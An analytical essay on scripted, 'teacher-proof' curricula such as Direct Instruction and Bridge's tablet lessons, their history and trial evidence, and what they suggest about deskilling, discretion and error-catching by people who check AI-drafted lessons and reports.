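# Teacher-Proof Curricula and the Human Oversight of AI-Generated Work

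## What teacher-proof curricula were and why they are compared with checking AI work

A teacher-proof curriculum is teaching material designed to give the same result whatever the skill or judgment of the teacher using it. The idea took hold in the United States from the late 1950s on, as scientists, psychologists and publishers began writing whole courses for other people to teach. The most detailed courses consist of scripted lessons that fix the teacher's words and steps, and often the timing. "Teacher-proof" is mostly a critic's term. In *The Teacher Technician*, Hlebowitsh (1990) applied it to programmed workbooks, some kinds of computer-based teaching, and packages that scripted what the teacher should say and do. He objected to the assumption behind them, that the school programme had to be protected from the teacher.

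Korbey (2025) points out in *Why US schools have fallen in love with scripted lessons* that Americans use "scripted" both for a text that the teacher reads out and for a general outline of what to cover each day or week. An outline leaves nearly all the teaching to the teacher, and the arguments about scripts mostly concern the stricter kind, which is read out. Some Houston schools under state control come close to that kind, with plans that allow ten seconds for logging on to a laptop and thirty for talking to a partner.

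### What a script looks like

The capitalized term Direct Instruction refers to the family of programmes that the American educator Siegfried Engelmann began in the 1960s. Its main reading course is Reading Mastery. Engelmann and Bruner (2008) explain in *Reading Mastery Signature Edition, Teacher's Guide, Grade K* that the teacher gets "the exact words" for each task rather than general suggestions. The teacher's words appear in blue, her actions in parentheses, and the children's expected answers in italics. The National Institute for Direct Instruction (2025) still trains teachers in these conventions.

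In the fourth exercise of the first kindergarten lesson, the children learn the sound of the letter *a*, as in "and". They sit in a semicircle within the teacher's reach. She holds up a page showing the letter above an arrow, with one ball at the arrow's start and another directly under the *a*. She touches the first ball, announces a new sound and says she will keep saying it for as long as she touches under it. She says "Get ready", waits one second, moves her finger quickly to the second ball and holds it there for two seconds while she says "aaa". She does all this three times. Then she tells the children it is their turn and repeats the cue, pause and movement, and they say "aaa" together until she moves her finger away. She replies, "Yes, aaa."

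If the children get it wrong, she goes straight to a correction in a box on the same page. She says the sound, then says it with the children, then has them say it alone. Engelmann and Bruner call these steps model, lead and test. She repeats the exercise until the group is "firm", meaning that every child answers clearly and on the signal, and only then calls on individual children. The exercise ends with a line of praise, also scripted: "Good saying aaa."

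The finger signals and pauses are meant to make everyone answer at the same instant, so that no child can copy a quicker neighbour and the teacher finds out what each of them knows. Engelmann and Bruner tell her to seat the weakest pupils directly in front of her. When one child makes a mistake alone, she corrects the whole group, on the assumption that others would have made it too. They also expect her to rehearse with a partner and to memorise the corrections until she can give them without hesitation. They see the ability to correct as the main difference between average and outstanding teachers of the programme. So "teacher-proof" only partly fits this material. The script sets the wording and the order of ideas, but delivering it is still demanding, and a newcomer could not learn to do it in an afternoon.

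### From programmed instruction to approved lists

Programmed instruction, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner and others promoted in the 1950s and 1960s, came closest to teaching without a teacher. A pupil worked alone through a long series of small steps, at a machine or in a workbook, and checked each answer before going on. The program's author had to settle everything in advance. The Mechner Foundation's manual *Programming for Automated Instruction* (2014), for example, tells writers to hold back a new term until the student can almost define it unaided.

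The science courses of the same period had a different origin. Yee and Kirst (1994), in *Lessons from the New Science Curriculum of the 1950s and 1960s*, date their start to 1956, when the National Science Foundation, the federal agency that funds research, paid Jerrold Zacharias of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to write a high-school physics course. People usually describe the courses as America's response to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The launch made the work more urgent, and courses in chemistry, biology and earth science followed. By the mid-1970s the direct cost had reached $117 million. The physics project produced a textbook, films, teacher guides, standardised tests and recommendations for cheap apparatus, according to California State University, Northridge.

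Research scientists chose the content of these courses and left teachers to pass it on. Some teachers helped try out and revise the units, but the developers deliberately kept teachers' associations, administrators and teacher trainers at a distance. Still, it is hard to call the courses teacher-proof in the sense of needing no skill to teach. Pupils were to discover things in the laboratory, so a teacher had to know the subject well and stay calm when an experiment gave an unexpected result. According to Physics Today, the physics committee's list of things it would not do included diminishing the role of the teacher. More than half of American school districts used at least one of the federally sponsored courses at first, though Yee and Kirst report that few classes used them as designed.

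That history may explain why writers disagree about when the teacher-proof era was. Stanley Pogrow, the creator of a supplementary programme for middle schools, told Education Week (1997) that the teacher-proof curricula of the 1960s "were terrible", though he did not see this as an argument against giving teachers specific tools. Hlebowitsh dates their popularity to the mid-1970s, during the "back to basics" movement. Pogrow probably means packaged courses, while Hlebowitsh probably means workbooks and word-for-word routines.

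Engelmann, Carl Bereiter and Jean Osborn first used Direct Instruction in the mid-1960s, in 20- to 30-minute sessions at a preschool for poor children at the University of Illinois. It soon became a commercial programme called DISTAR, and the federal government included it in Project Follow Through, a large comparison of teaching models in poor communities. In the mid-1980s Robert Slavin of Johns Hopkins University designed Success for All for failing schools in Baltimore. Success for All gives each school a 90-minute daily reading period with scripted lessons and set activities.

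The federal government then funded programmes of this type. The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, created Reading First, which granted roughly a billion dollars a year for early reading in poor schools. Schools had to use methods backed by scientific research, and many bought tightly structured phonics programmes such as Open Court, which Los Angeles and other large districts used in those years. Low-cost private school chains abroad had another reason to centralise lesson writing. Bridge International Academies, which opened its first school in Nairobi in 2009, recruited many teachers with little formal training. A central office writes the lessons, and teachers read them from a tablet computer.

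The current American push is for "high-quality instructional materials", meaning courses that reviewers have judged to match a state's standards. In 2017 the Council of Chief State School Officers, which represents the heads of state education departments, set up a network to promote them, and The Hechinger Report says at least 13 states have joined. Peak (2026) finds in *Your state probably hasn't approved any Direct Instruction programs. Why not?* that 36 states now keep lists of reading programmes, some as recommendations and some as requirements. Texas has even paid for its own lessons, the Bluebonnet materials.

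However, whether a state approves a programme is a separate question from whether the programme is scripted. Only Alaska, Arizona, Colorado and Pennsylvania list Reading Mastery as a core programme. Its publisher, McGraw Hill, did not submit it to most of the other states because a company vice president doubted that a 60-year-old design could meet their newer demands. Texas, for example, wants an online portal where parents can browse the books. The lists alone also give districts limited help in choosing a programme. Schwartz (2026) reports in *How Should States Evaluate Reading Curricula?* that critics of California's proposed list complain that it gives districts too little information to choose well.

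### Raising the floor and controlling the content

People who argue about scripts often confuse two largely unrelated aims. One is to ensure that even a child with a badly trained teacher gets a decent lesson. The other is to control what children learn instead of leaving that choice to each teacher or district.

The case for using scripted lessons to set a minimum quality of teaching is strongest where schools cannot find trained staff. Matthew Kraft, an economist at Brown University, told Korbey that nearly 40 per cent of American districts had begun the previous school year with at least one unfilled teaching post. The people who cover those classes often teach outside their own subject, and a supplied lesson may well be better than one they could write the night before. Kraft also thinks scripted curricula have appealed to officials as a faster and perhaps cheaper fix than building up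 the profession.

The physics committee wanted scientists to control what counted as physics, but it still needed able teachers to make the course work. Many of today's state lists also serve to control content, since they replace a long tradition of local choice. Officials have understandable reasons for this. Jared Myracle, who runs literacy teaching for the schools of Memphis, told Korbey that ten years ago he would find work two or three grades below the proper level in classroom after classroom.

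The two aims differ in how they apply to a teacher who could do better than the script. A programme meant only to guarantee a minimum standard has no reason to make her follow it, but one meant to teach every class the same thing does, however skilled she is. Many programmes pursue both aims, so their defenders can answer a complaint about control by pointing to the needs of beginners. Poetter (2026), a hostile critic, argues in *Scripted Curriculum, Past and Present* that the real goal is neither and that scripts are a step towards privatising the schools. That seems too strong, since the shortage of teachers explains much of the use of scripts.

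### Fidelity and adaptation

Fidelity is how closely a teacher follows the materials as written. Part of its attraction is that supervisors can measure it. For example, the first lesson of *Direct Instruction Spoken English*, a course on Engelmann's website, ZigSite, comes with an observer's checklist. The observer notes whether the teacher pointed before asking, tapped once for each word, kept the same pace when modelling, leading and testing, and ended a correction after about seven tries. An observer can answer most of the questions by watching and listening from the back of the room.

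Adaptation means changing supplied materials to suit particular pupils. Poetter describes teachers in Ohio both following scripts and adapting them. In the autumn of 2025, his trainee teachers told him about primary school teachers who read the script aloud, finished early and let the children play learning games on their devices. The following spring, he watched a trainee and her supervising teacher in a fifth-grade class that also had a scripted course. They had studied the script but never read it aloud, and they taught the same concepts and skills through their own activities. Poetter much preferred the second class. However, he was supervising the trainee there and knew about the other classrooms only second-hand, so his comparison illustrates the two practices but doesn't establish which works better.

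Adaptation can also ruin a lesson. Schunn, a co-director of the Institute for Learning at the University of Pittsburgh, writes of "lethal mutations", changes that remove the part of a lesson that the learning depended on. For example, a teacher short of time might drop the closing task, or skip the hands-on activity because someone has lost the setup instructions. Schunn rejects strict fidelity as a remedy, partly because it also forbids improvements. He proposes "integrity" instead, which lets a teacher swap one example for another as long as the new one serves the same purpose. This is demanding, because the teacher has to know what purpose the old example served.

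Most people in the dispute want something between the extremes. David Steiner of Johns Hopkins, who favours following a script, told The Hechinger Report that he did not mean "every last letter". Even Reading Mastery allows faster groups to skip up to 37 of the 160 lessons, though test results determine which groups may do so.

### The comparison with AI, and three questions

Teacher-proof curricula are compared with AI because in both cases a person is accountable for work that she did not produce. A teacher who reads out a Reading Mastery lesson answers for it when a parent complains or a child fails to learn, and a person who passes on a report or lesson plan drafted by an AI system is in much the same position. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026), which draws on interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, starts from the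 premise that the teacher remains accountable for whatever reaches the class, so each piece of work she hands to AI gives her the new task of checking what comes back. When an organisation assigns that task to someone, it is generally called human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system's output and intervening when needed. Unlike AI output, a printed script is the same for thousands of teachers, so its developers can test it beforehand, and a fault that one teacher reports is in every copy. An AI system writes something new for each request, and often nobody has read it before the user does. The user can usually ask for another draft, too, which no one can do with a printed lesson.

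Three questions apply to both kinds of work. One is whether a person who presents supplied work keeps the ability to produce it. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had because the work no longer uses it, as might happen to a teacher who planned her own reading lessons for fifteen years and then spent ten reading from a book. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because someone or something else does the work that would have taught it. The likely case is a beginner whose first classroom came with a script. Researchers need different evidence for each, since only the veteran has earlier unscripted teaching to compare with. Scripts might also build skill, and Engelmann and Bruner promise teachers that they will gain it if they practice.

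Discretion is the recognised authority and practical freedom to depart from supplied work. A person can have one without the other. Schunn expects teachers under a strict fidelity rule to go back to their old materials once the observers have left, so they have freedom without authority. An employee who has the right to overrule an AI system but only a few seconds for each case has authority but little freedom. Oversight is meaningful when the person doing it has the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome.

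The last question is about error-catching, which means noticing a fault in supplied work and stopping or correcting it before it does harm. It depends on the other two, because a person needs enough knowledge to see the fault and enough discretion to act on it. The training that comes with scripts directs teachers' attention to children's errors rather than to faults in the script. Engelmann and Bruner list four kinds of children's behaviour for the teacher to correct: not looking, not answering, answering off the signal and answering wrongly. An observer using the ZigSite checklist could pass a teacher who tapped perfectly while teaching a misprinted word. With people who use AI, the more common worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A user with this bias may be free to change a draft and still leave the mistake in.

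## The arguments about planning, skill and the ability to catch errors

People need to know what a good lesson or report looks like to notice a fault in someone else's, and they mostly learn that by producing their own. Critics of scripted lessons therefore worry about what teachers lose when others plan their lessons. They took the argument from the study of factories.

### Planning in one place, work in another

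Harry Braverman, an American coppersmith who became a publisher, built the argument on the ideas of Frederick Taylor, the engineer who began promoting "scientific management" in the 1890s. *The Degradation of Work in the Twentieth Century* (Braverman, 1974) describes Taylor's system in three steps. Managers first collect what the workers know about their trade and turn it into rules. They then move "all possible brain work" out of the workshop and into a planning office. Finally, the office uses this knowledge to direct every step of the job, giving each worker written instructions at least a day ahead that set the task, the method and the exact time allowed.

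Braverman used the phrase "the separation of conception from execution" for moving planning from workers to a planning office. Taylor wanted this separation because workers who understood a job better than their managers could hide how fast it could be done. Once the office had the knowledge, the workers no longer needed it, and new workers never acquired it. According to Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, many junior supervisors also came to work "more or less blindly". The classroom observer with the ZigSite checklist is in a similar position.

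Braverman's argument has a consequence for catching errors, though that was not his subject. When an instruction card gives the wrong depth for a cut, a machinist who knows the reason for the depth can tell, but one who knows only the card will make the wrong cut.

Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that Braverman found the "deskilling thesis" to which readers often reduce his work, in which capitalism pushes workers steadily into simpler jobs, too simple. He accepted that the growth of technical and office jobs complicated the picture, and he quoted Taylor's defence at length. Taylor held that an intelligent labourer, with the planning office behind him, could do much of a machinist's work for better pay, while the machinist could rise to foreman. Braverman answered that such promotions are typical of periods of rapid growth and hide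 a long decline in skill. He added that after a few generations people's idea of what counts as skill has also sunk, so they no longer notice the decline.

Both points apply to schools. An untrained teacher who gives a decent reading lesson from a script is in the labourer's position, and so are her pupils, who are better off than they would have been without the script. But in a school where every teacher began with a script, no one can compare their teaching with how they taught before, so the staff would find it hard to notice never-skilling.

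Michael Apple, a curriculum scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, brought the argument into education. His *Curricular Form and the Logic of Technical Control* (1981) examined the form of school courses rather than their content. By technical control he meant control built into the design of the work, as when an assembly line sets the pace without a foreman's orders. A packaged course that supplies the objectives, the teacher's lines, the expected answers and the tests controls teachers in the same way. His objection therefore applies even to a package with excellent content, because the teacher still has nothing to decide.

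Apple and Teitelbaum (1986) argued in *Are Teachers Losing Control of their Skills and Curriculum?* that teachers were losing both to outside authority. Apple thought that teachers who stop planning much of their own work forget how to do it well. But he thought packaged courses also "reskill" teachers as managers, who become good at moving groups through material, keeping records and keeping order.

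This is a fair description of the signals and seating plan a Reading Mastery teacher learns to use, but she also learns to correct students' errors, which is teaching rather than management. Apple's 1981 argument also rests mainly on features of the materials, so it gives a reason to expect a loss of skill but does not measure one.

How much planning skill scripts could destroy also depends on how much teachers had. Hlebowitsh cites John Goodlad's 1984 study of American schools, which found that undemanding lectures, broken up by routine seatwork, were standard practice in every subject. Teachers who worked like that can't have had much planning skill to lose. Hlebowitsh also blames teachers for "defaulting" on their autonomy by taking up one reform after another without question. If he is right, packaged lessons may be partly a result of weak planning as well as a cause of it.

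### The person kept on to catch failures

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, raised a related worry, though she was not concerned with class conflict. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in which a computer runs the process and a person watches, ready to take over. She observed that designers automate because they consider the human operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

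Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. An operator who has spent a long time only watching has become a beginner again, and he will probably have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual. His knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge does not think classroom training can replace practice, since people who have never applied such knowledge understand little of it and remember less. She feared that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had acquired on manual controls, and that later generations would not have those skills.

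Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Operators also stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not ensure that they check, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who cannot redo the computer's calculation can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If managers installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why they should trust that judgment to overrule it.

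She also found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence, a remark that applies almost exactly to scripted teaching.

Parts of Bainbridge's argument apply to classrooms better than others. A teacher with a script is busy throughout the lesson, so the half-hour limit on watching hardly applies to her. She is more like an operator who works the controls on a computer's advice, and Bainbridge expected such a person to react more slowly and get no practice in thinking for himself. But the teacher can read tomorrow's lesson this evening. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time, so a teacher with a free evening is much better placed than an operator facing an alarm. Bainbridge's paper is very short and relies on other people's experiments, and she did not follow operators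 for years to measure how much skill they had lost.

*Ironies of Automation* may fit office work with AI more closely than it fits teaching. The commentary *AI and the ironies of automation* applies it to people who monitor AI agents and step in if something goes wrong. Their work is much closer than a teacher's to that of Bainbridge's control-room operators, because it may be mostly watching.

### Faulty lessons as a design problem

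Engelmann thought that most lessons failed in their design, before a teacher opened the book. *Engelmann on 'Making up for What Amy Doesn't Know'*, an extract from a 1992 book, describes a fourth-grade teacher called Amy whose textbook covers "main idea". In the first three passages, the opening sentence states the main idea, and by the third every hand goes up. In the fourth passage, no single sentence states it. The children offer the first sentence, then the last, then the first two together, while Amy keeps asking for "the whole main idea". The first three examples had taught them that the opening sentence states the main idea, and an earlier counter-example would have prevented this.

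Amy can see that her class is stuck but not why. Apple would presumably say that a teacher who planned her own lessons would have spotted the flaw. Engelmann thought hardly any teacher would, because teachers would need several years of intensive training to become competent lesson designers.

Engelmann based this on experience. At the Illinois preschool in the 1960s he taught without a script, and the trouble began when he had to train other people. In *Critique of Lowercased d i (direct instruction)*, he recalls Valerie Anderson, a bright trainee who sat next to him for half a school year and was several times frustrated to tears. She could not keep her wording consistent or invent good examples. Inventing good examples is harder than it looks. The children learned to add by starting at the first number and counting on by the second. Given 2 + 4, many of them counted "3, 4" and stopped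 because they had reached the word "four". With 4 + 2, they counted "5, 6" and could not make that mistake. A problem like 2 + 2 has a different flaw, because children can answer correctly without knowing which 2 to start from.

The preschool tried to train more than a dozen teachers in this way, and those who got less help than Anderson did badly. So the staff gave trainees ordered lists of examples, and later scripts with the wording and some of the corrections. By Engelmann's estimate, this cut training time to less than a third, and a newcomer with a couple of weeks' teaching was as effective as Anderson had been after five months. These are his own recollections, and he gives no pupil scores for the comparison. He also says that some trainees began to read out the script without paying attention to the children's answers.

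After six months, Anderson knew how pupils respond when every detail of a lesson is right. Engelmann says this allowed her to criticise poor teaching and see how to change it, and she later became the principal author of the Open Court reading programme. His claim that newcomers with scripts matched her is about how well they taught. He doesn't say they could criticise a lesson as she could, and catching errors in supplied lessons depends on that ability.

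Defenders of scripts reply that designing a lesson and delivering it are separate skills, so specialising should improve both. In Education Week in 1996, Pogrow compared asking teachers to write their own curriculum with asking an actor to write the Shakespeare play before performing it. His opponent, Ms. Jervis, objected that good teaching is much more than reading a script, because classrooms are alive. Pogrow thought this undervalued what actors do. The Christensen Institute's *Teaching in the machine age* (2017) adds that good ready-made courses can raise results for less effective teachers and give expert ones more time for pupils with unusual needs.

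The analogy between teachers and actors is better than Jervis allowed, because an actor who has never written a play can often tell when a line makes no sense. But it doesn't overcome Hlebowitsh's objection that a teacher who concentrates on delivery never asks whether the aim of the lesson suits her class or is worth pursuing.

In Engelmann's system, errors mainly show up in pupils' wrong answers. In a 1992 interview published in *In His Own Words* (Heward, Kimball and colleagues, 2021), he explained that when children keep making the same mistake, they have learned something other than what the designer intended, and the designer can then rewrite the lesson. According to the University of Oregon's *What is Direct Instruction?*, the developers revise every programme extensively in this way after field tests. This works only if teachers in the field test stick to the script. Athabasca University's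 *Engelmann's Theory of Instruction* explains that researchers cannot hold the learner constant, so they have to hold the instruction constant. If fifty teachers each reword an explanation, the designer cannot tell whether the children's mistakes come from the lesson or from the rewording.

This is a good argument for fidelity that critics of scripts tend to overlook. It supports strict fidelity much more strongly while developers are testing a course than in the years afterwards. Field tests also reveal only the faults that make children answer wrongly. A history lesson with a false date would pass, because the children would learn the date and repeat it.

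In the 1992 interview, Engelmann said he wanted the consequences of failure to fall on administrators first, since teachers do what their superiors permit or require. This is consistent with his giving teachers little discretion.

### A simple model of errors

A small calculation helps to show where the two sides really disagree. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose the writers of a course make E errors and the publisher's reviewers remove a share q of them. The teacher notices each remaining error with probability p, and d is the probability that she may act on an error she has noticed. Then:

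errors reaching pupils = E(1 − q)(1 − pd)

With E = 50 and q = 0.6, 20 errors reach the teacher. If p, her chance of noticing an error, is 0.5 and d is 0.9, she stops 45 per cent of them and 11 get through. If the school enforces the script strictly and d falls to 0.1, 19 get through, although she notices as many as before. If d stays at 0.9 and p halves to 0.25, 15.5 get through. Schools with identical lessons could well differ this much in d, since Tes reports that some let teachers leave the script in a drawer while others make it compulsory.

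Because p and d multiply, changing one has little effect when the other is low. At d = 0.1, halving p raises the number of errors that get through only from 19 to 19.5. A school that forbids changes would therefore barely notice its teachers losing their judgment until it wanted to use that judgment again.

The formula leaves out the errors that teachers add when they change a lesson, which are Engelmann's main concern. Suppose a completely free teacher would add *a* errors of her own, and a less free one proportionately fewer. Freedom then reduces the total only if *a* is smaller than *p* times the number of errors that reach her. The teacher who notices half of 20 errors can add up to 10 before freedom does harm, while a beginner who notices a quarter of them can add only 5. If the publisher removes 90 per cent of the errors instead of 60, so that 5 are left, even the better teacher must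 add fewer than 2.5 for freedom to help. So the case for discretion weakens as the lessons improve, and much of the dispute over scripts is about how large these quantities are for real teachers and courses. Apple's objection to outside control does not depend on these quantities, since he would object even if the course were perfect.

The formula also treats the teacher's chance of noticing an error as independent of the quality of the publisher's check. This is unlikely to be true, because reviewers remove the obvious errors first and the ones that remain are harder to spot. Trust is a bigger problem. Suppose the publisher improves its check from 0.6 to 0.7, so that 15 errors reach the teacher instead of 20. If she reads as carefully as before, 8.25 get through. But if she hears about the improvement and relaxes, and her p drops from 0.5 to 0.25, about 11.6 get through, which is more than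 the original 11. If p falls below about 0.3, the better check no longer reduces the number of errors that get through. Bainbridge's operators relax in the same way when they stop checking a system that has long worked.

Low discretion probably lowers p as well. A teacher who isn't allowed to correct anything has little reason to look for mistakes, and if Bainbridge and Apple are right that skills decline with disuse, after some years she will be less able to find them.

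### Scripts and AI output compared

The same quantities apply to a person who checks AI output, but the conditions are different. Conditions also vary between a teacher checking an AI-drafted lesson and an office worker checking an AI-drafted report.

| | Printed script | AI-drafted lesson | AI-drafted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The same for every class | New for each request | New for each request |
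| Check before it reaches the user | Editors, sometimes field tests | Often none | Often none |
| Correcting a fault | Once, for everyone | One copy at a time | One copy at a time |
| Seeing the effect | Within seconds, from the pupils | Within seconds, from the pupils | Late or never |

When many teachers use the same fixed text, their weak checks can add up. If 500 teachers use a script and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is above 99 per cent. The only reader of an AI draft has just a 1 per cent chance. The script's advantage disappears if the teacher who spots the error has nobody to tell or the publisher ignores her, and it shrinks if all 500 have the same gap in their knowledge. Even if the publisher corrects the error, some classes will already have had the faulty lesson.

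Engelmann's field tests also need a fixed text. An AI developer can test a model on thousands of sample requests and make a type of error rarer for all users at once, but this is weak evidence about the particular lesson a teacher receives. A school can partly solve this problem by saving a good AI lesson, having an expert check it and sharing it with other classes, which in effect turns the lesson into a script.

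Teachers have a large advantage over most people who check AI output because they see the result at once. Reading Mastery makes the most of this by having the whole group answer together. But children's faces and answers are better at revealing a confusing explanation than a false statement, since a class will repeat a wrong date in unison. Amy's pupils were confident for three passages while they learned the wrong rule. Someone who writes a report with AI may get no such signal, because the report's readers are elsewhere and may not know enough to object. Bainbridge held that people develop working knowledge only by using it and getting feedback, so this person would also lose a way of learning.

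Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so that the operator would notice. A false figure in a well-written AI draft is hard to notice, because the sentence containing it reads as smoothly as the rest. But users can ask the system for its reasons, and if a second draft disagrees with the first, they know where to check.

### What the arguments predict

The two sides' predictions about skill can both be true. Engelmann's account implies that new teachers with scripts will soon get better results than equally new teachers who plan for themselves. Braverman, Apple and Bainbridge would expect veterans to lose their planning skills gradually and beginners never to develop them. A school's test scores could therefore rise while it runs out of people able to write a lesson, so trials that measure only pupils' results cannot show whether scripts deskill teachers. It would count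 against the critics if teachers with years of scripted work could plan a lesson unaided as well as colleagues who had always planned. This might happen if the materials were written to teach the teacher as well as the pupils.

The loss of skill should be greater for many AI users than for teachers who follow a script. A scripted teacher still practises teaching and may become very good at it, while someone who forwards an AI-drafted report has, at most, practised reading it. Experiments have begun to measure the loss among AI users.

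Teachers under strict fidelity rules often lack the freedom to act on what they notice, whereas most AI users can change any word they like but have difficulty noticing what needs changing. Giving AI users a formal right to overrule the system should therefore achieve little by itself. Users who must meet a quota or have only a few seconds for each case are an exception, because they are as constrained as scripted teachers.

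Thorough checking also uses up the time the supplied work was meant to save. Bainbridge describes a study in which a control system performed worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. People with deadlines will notice the lost time immediately and be tempted to check less. The reported time savings from AI should therefore be largest where people check least.

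Users of both kinds of material are likely to notice faults that cause immediate, visible trouble and miss the ones that don't. They are also likely to notice a smaller share of the faults as the supplied work becomes more reliable. The total number of errors may still fall, as it does in the model whenever the better check outweighs the lost attention, but users will be less likely to catch the errors that remain.

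Bainbridge recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. Similarly, a teacher could plan one unit a term herself, and an AI user could write some of her own drafts before looking at the system's version. If the disuse argument is right, people who keep up this kind of practice should catch more errors than people who are only taught what to look for. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems, where operators rarely need to step in, might need the greatest investment in training. Organisations that adopt supplied work to save money on training have a reason to resist that advice.

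## Controlled trials of scripted lessons

Researchers have compared scripted lessons with ordinary teaching since the 1960s, and in most of the comparisons children taught from a script scored higher, which favours Engelmann. It is less clear how large the gain is when someone other than a programme's supporters measures it, and we may learn very little from the scores about how the script affected the teacher.

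Most of these studies report an effect size, which is the average score of the group with the script minus the comparison group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). This lets researchers compare results from different tests. An effect size of 0.5 would raise a child ranked 50th from the bottom in a group of a hundred to about 69th. Education researchers have traditionally treated 0.25 as the smallest difference that matters in a school, and few programmes reach 0.3.

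### Project Follow Through

*The Effectiveness of Direct Instruction Curricula* (Stockard, Wood and colleagues, 2018) describes Follow Through as a comparison of more than 20 teaching models in high-poverty communities over several years. Direct Instruction ran at 19 sites that varied widely in population and geography. Outside evaluators found that it was the only model with significantly positive effects on every outcome they measured.

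Follow Through wasn't a randomised trial. Each community chose its model, and communities that chose the strictest programme may have differed from the others in ways that also affected reading scores. The evaluators used several comparison groups and kinds of analysis to adjust for this, but nobody can be sure that was enough.

Abt Associates, the research company that analysed the data, published its report in 1977. The next year Ernest House, Gene Glass and colleagues attacked the report in the *Harvard Educational Review*. They objected that the tests mostly covered the basic skills that models like Direct Instruction taught, and that results varied more between towns using the same model than between models. Abt's staff defended the evaluation in the same issue. Their report had already listed the variation between towns among its main findings.

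The complaint about the tests seems to me the weaker one, since a programme meant to teach poor children to read should be judged by a reading test. The same materials gave quite different results in different towns, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to call a curriculum teacher-proof.

Engelmann's allies had expected the findings to spread the programme across the country, and they still resent that this didn't happen. Stockard and colleagues blame "a variety of political machinations". Douglas Carnine, a co-author of Engelmann's, wrote a pamphlet on the affair, *Why Education Experts Resist Effective Practices*. There may well have been resistance, but school officials who followed the argument in 1978 also had reason to hesitate, because outside experts were disputing the evaluation with the people who had carried it out.

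### Fifty years of Direct Instruction studies

In a meta-analysis, Stockard and colleagues combined almost 4,000 effects from 328 studies of Direct Instruction that appeared between 1966 and 2016. The average effect was 0.54 overall and 0.51 for reading. Every estimate was positive, and all were statistically significant except some for attitudes, self-esteem and behaviour. Children kept most of their gains after they left the programme, and those who had spent longer in it gained more.

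Those are very large numbers for education, so it is reasonable to ask who produced them. Jean Stockard's publications page, *Work Related to Direct Instruction*, lists several books she edited for the press of the National Institute for Direct Instruction, including one by Engelmann. The search for studies began with the Institute's bibliography. The team also went through four periodicals devoted to Direct Instruction and asked an email list of Direct Instruction researchers, who are likely to remember the successes, to send in any studies that were missing.

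As a precaution, the team also searched general databases and included dissertations, master's theses and unpublished reports, where disappointing results are more likely to appear. If supporters had been leaving bad results unpublished, the unpublished studies should have shown smaller effects than the journal articles, but effects did not differ systematically by type of publication.

Eppley and Dudley-Marling, two critics of the programme, object to the near-exclusive attention to letters and sounds, since other things also affect how well a child reads. They also advise readers to look closely at how researchers designed these studies. This advice has some force, because Stockard and colleagues accepted any design from which they could calculate an effect, including comparisons without random assignment. They did exclude studies they judged to have moderate or serious flaws. An earlier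 meta-analysis restricted to randomised trials still found effects of 0.53 for reading and 1.03 for mathematics.

The effect of Direct Instruction is smaller when it is used to reform whole schools. A 2003 review of such programmes put it at only 0.15, a figure that Stockard and colleagues mention only briefly, as the lowest in the earlier literature. They say they expected smaller studies to find larger effects, because researchers can keep a closer eye on how teachers deliver the lessons. I suspect that this supervision explains much of the gap between 0.15 and 0.54. According to Education Week (1999), only 150 schools were using Direct Instruction as a whole-school model in 1998, while thousands more used the materials in remedial and special education classes. A state considering imposing a script on ordinary schools should probably expect an effect closer to 0.15 than to 0.54.

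Success for All, a reading programme, did less well in a trial that did not have its developer among the investigators. Two American trials assigned whole schools at random to use the programme or carry on as before. Geoffrey Borman led the first, published in 2007, and Robert Slavin, who created the programme, was one of the researchers. After three years, pupils in the programme's schools were ahead in all the reading skills tested. MDRC, an independent research organisation, ran the second trial and reported in 2015. It found a reliable gain in phonics, the skill of sounding words out, but no reliable gain in comprehension. The difference could have arisen without any cheating, because a developer who takes part in a trial will naturally make sure that the schools get good training and support, and other schools that buy the programme may not get the same help.

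### The Bridge lottery in Kenya

The best evidence on scripting at scale comes from Bridge International Academies, a low-cost school chain whose teachers read lessons from a tablet. *Can Education be Standardized?* (Gray-Lobe, Keats and colleagues, 2022) studies a lottery in which a charity offered 10,000 two-year scholarships to Bridge schools. More than 25,000 eligible children applied. After two years, the researchers tested the children at home in mathematics, English and Kiswahili, and tested primary pupils in science and social studies too. Consultants had written the tests from the national curriculum, so having seen Bridge's lessons gave pupils no special advantage.

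Some scholarship winners didn't go to Bridge, and some losers paid to go. Among primary pupils who would otherwise probably have gone to a public school, winning raised the share at Bridge from about one in six to about one in two. Winners scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on average than losers, and the researchers had to scale up this difference to estimate the effect of attending Bridge. If the scholarship worked only by getting children into Bridge, all of the gain must come from the roughly 35 in every 100 winners whom it brought there. Dividing 0.29 by 0.35 gives them an average gain of about 0.8 standard deviations.

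| | Winning the scholarship | Two years at Bridge, in standard deviations of fourth-grade scores | Two years at Bridge, in standard deviations of the child's own starting grade | Extra years of schooling gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Pre-primary | 0.47 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 1.48 |

The third and fourth columns show the same gain. They differ only because scores vary more in some reference groups than in others, so comparing effect sizes between studies requires care. Even the smaller figures are higher than 90 per cent of the effects found in a large review of education research.

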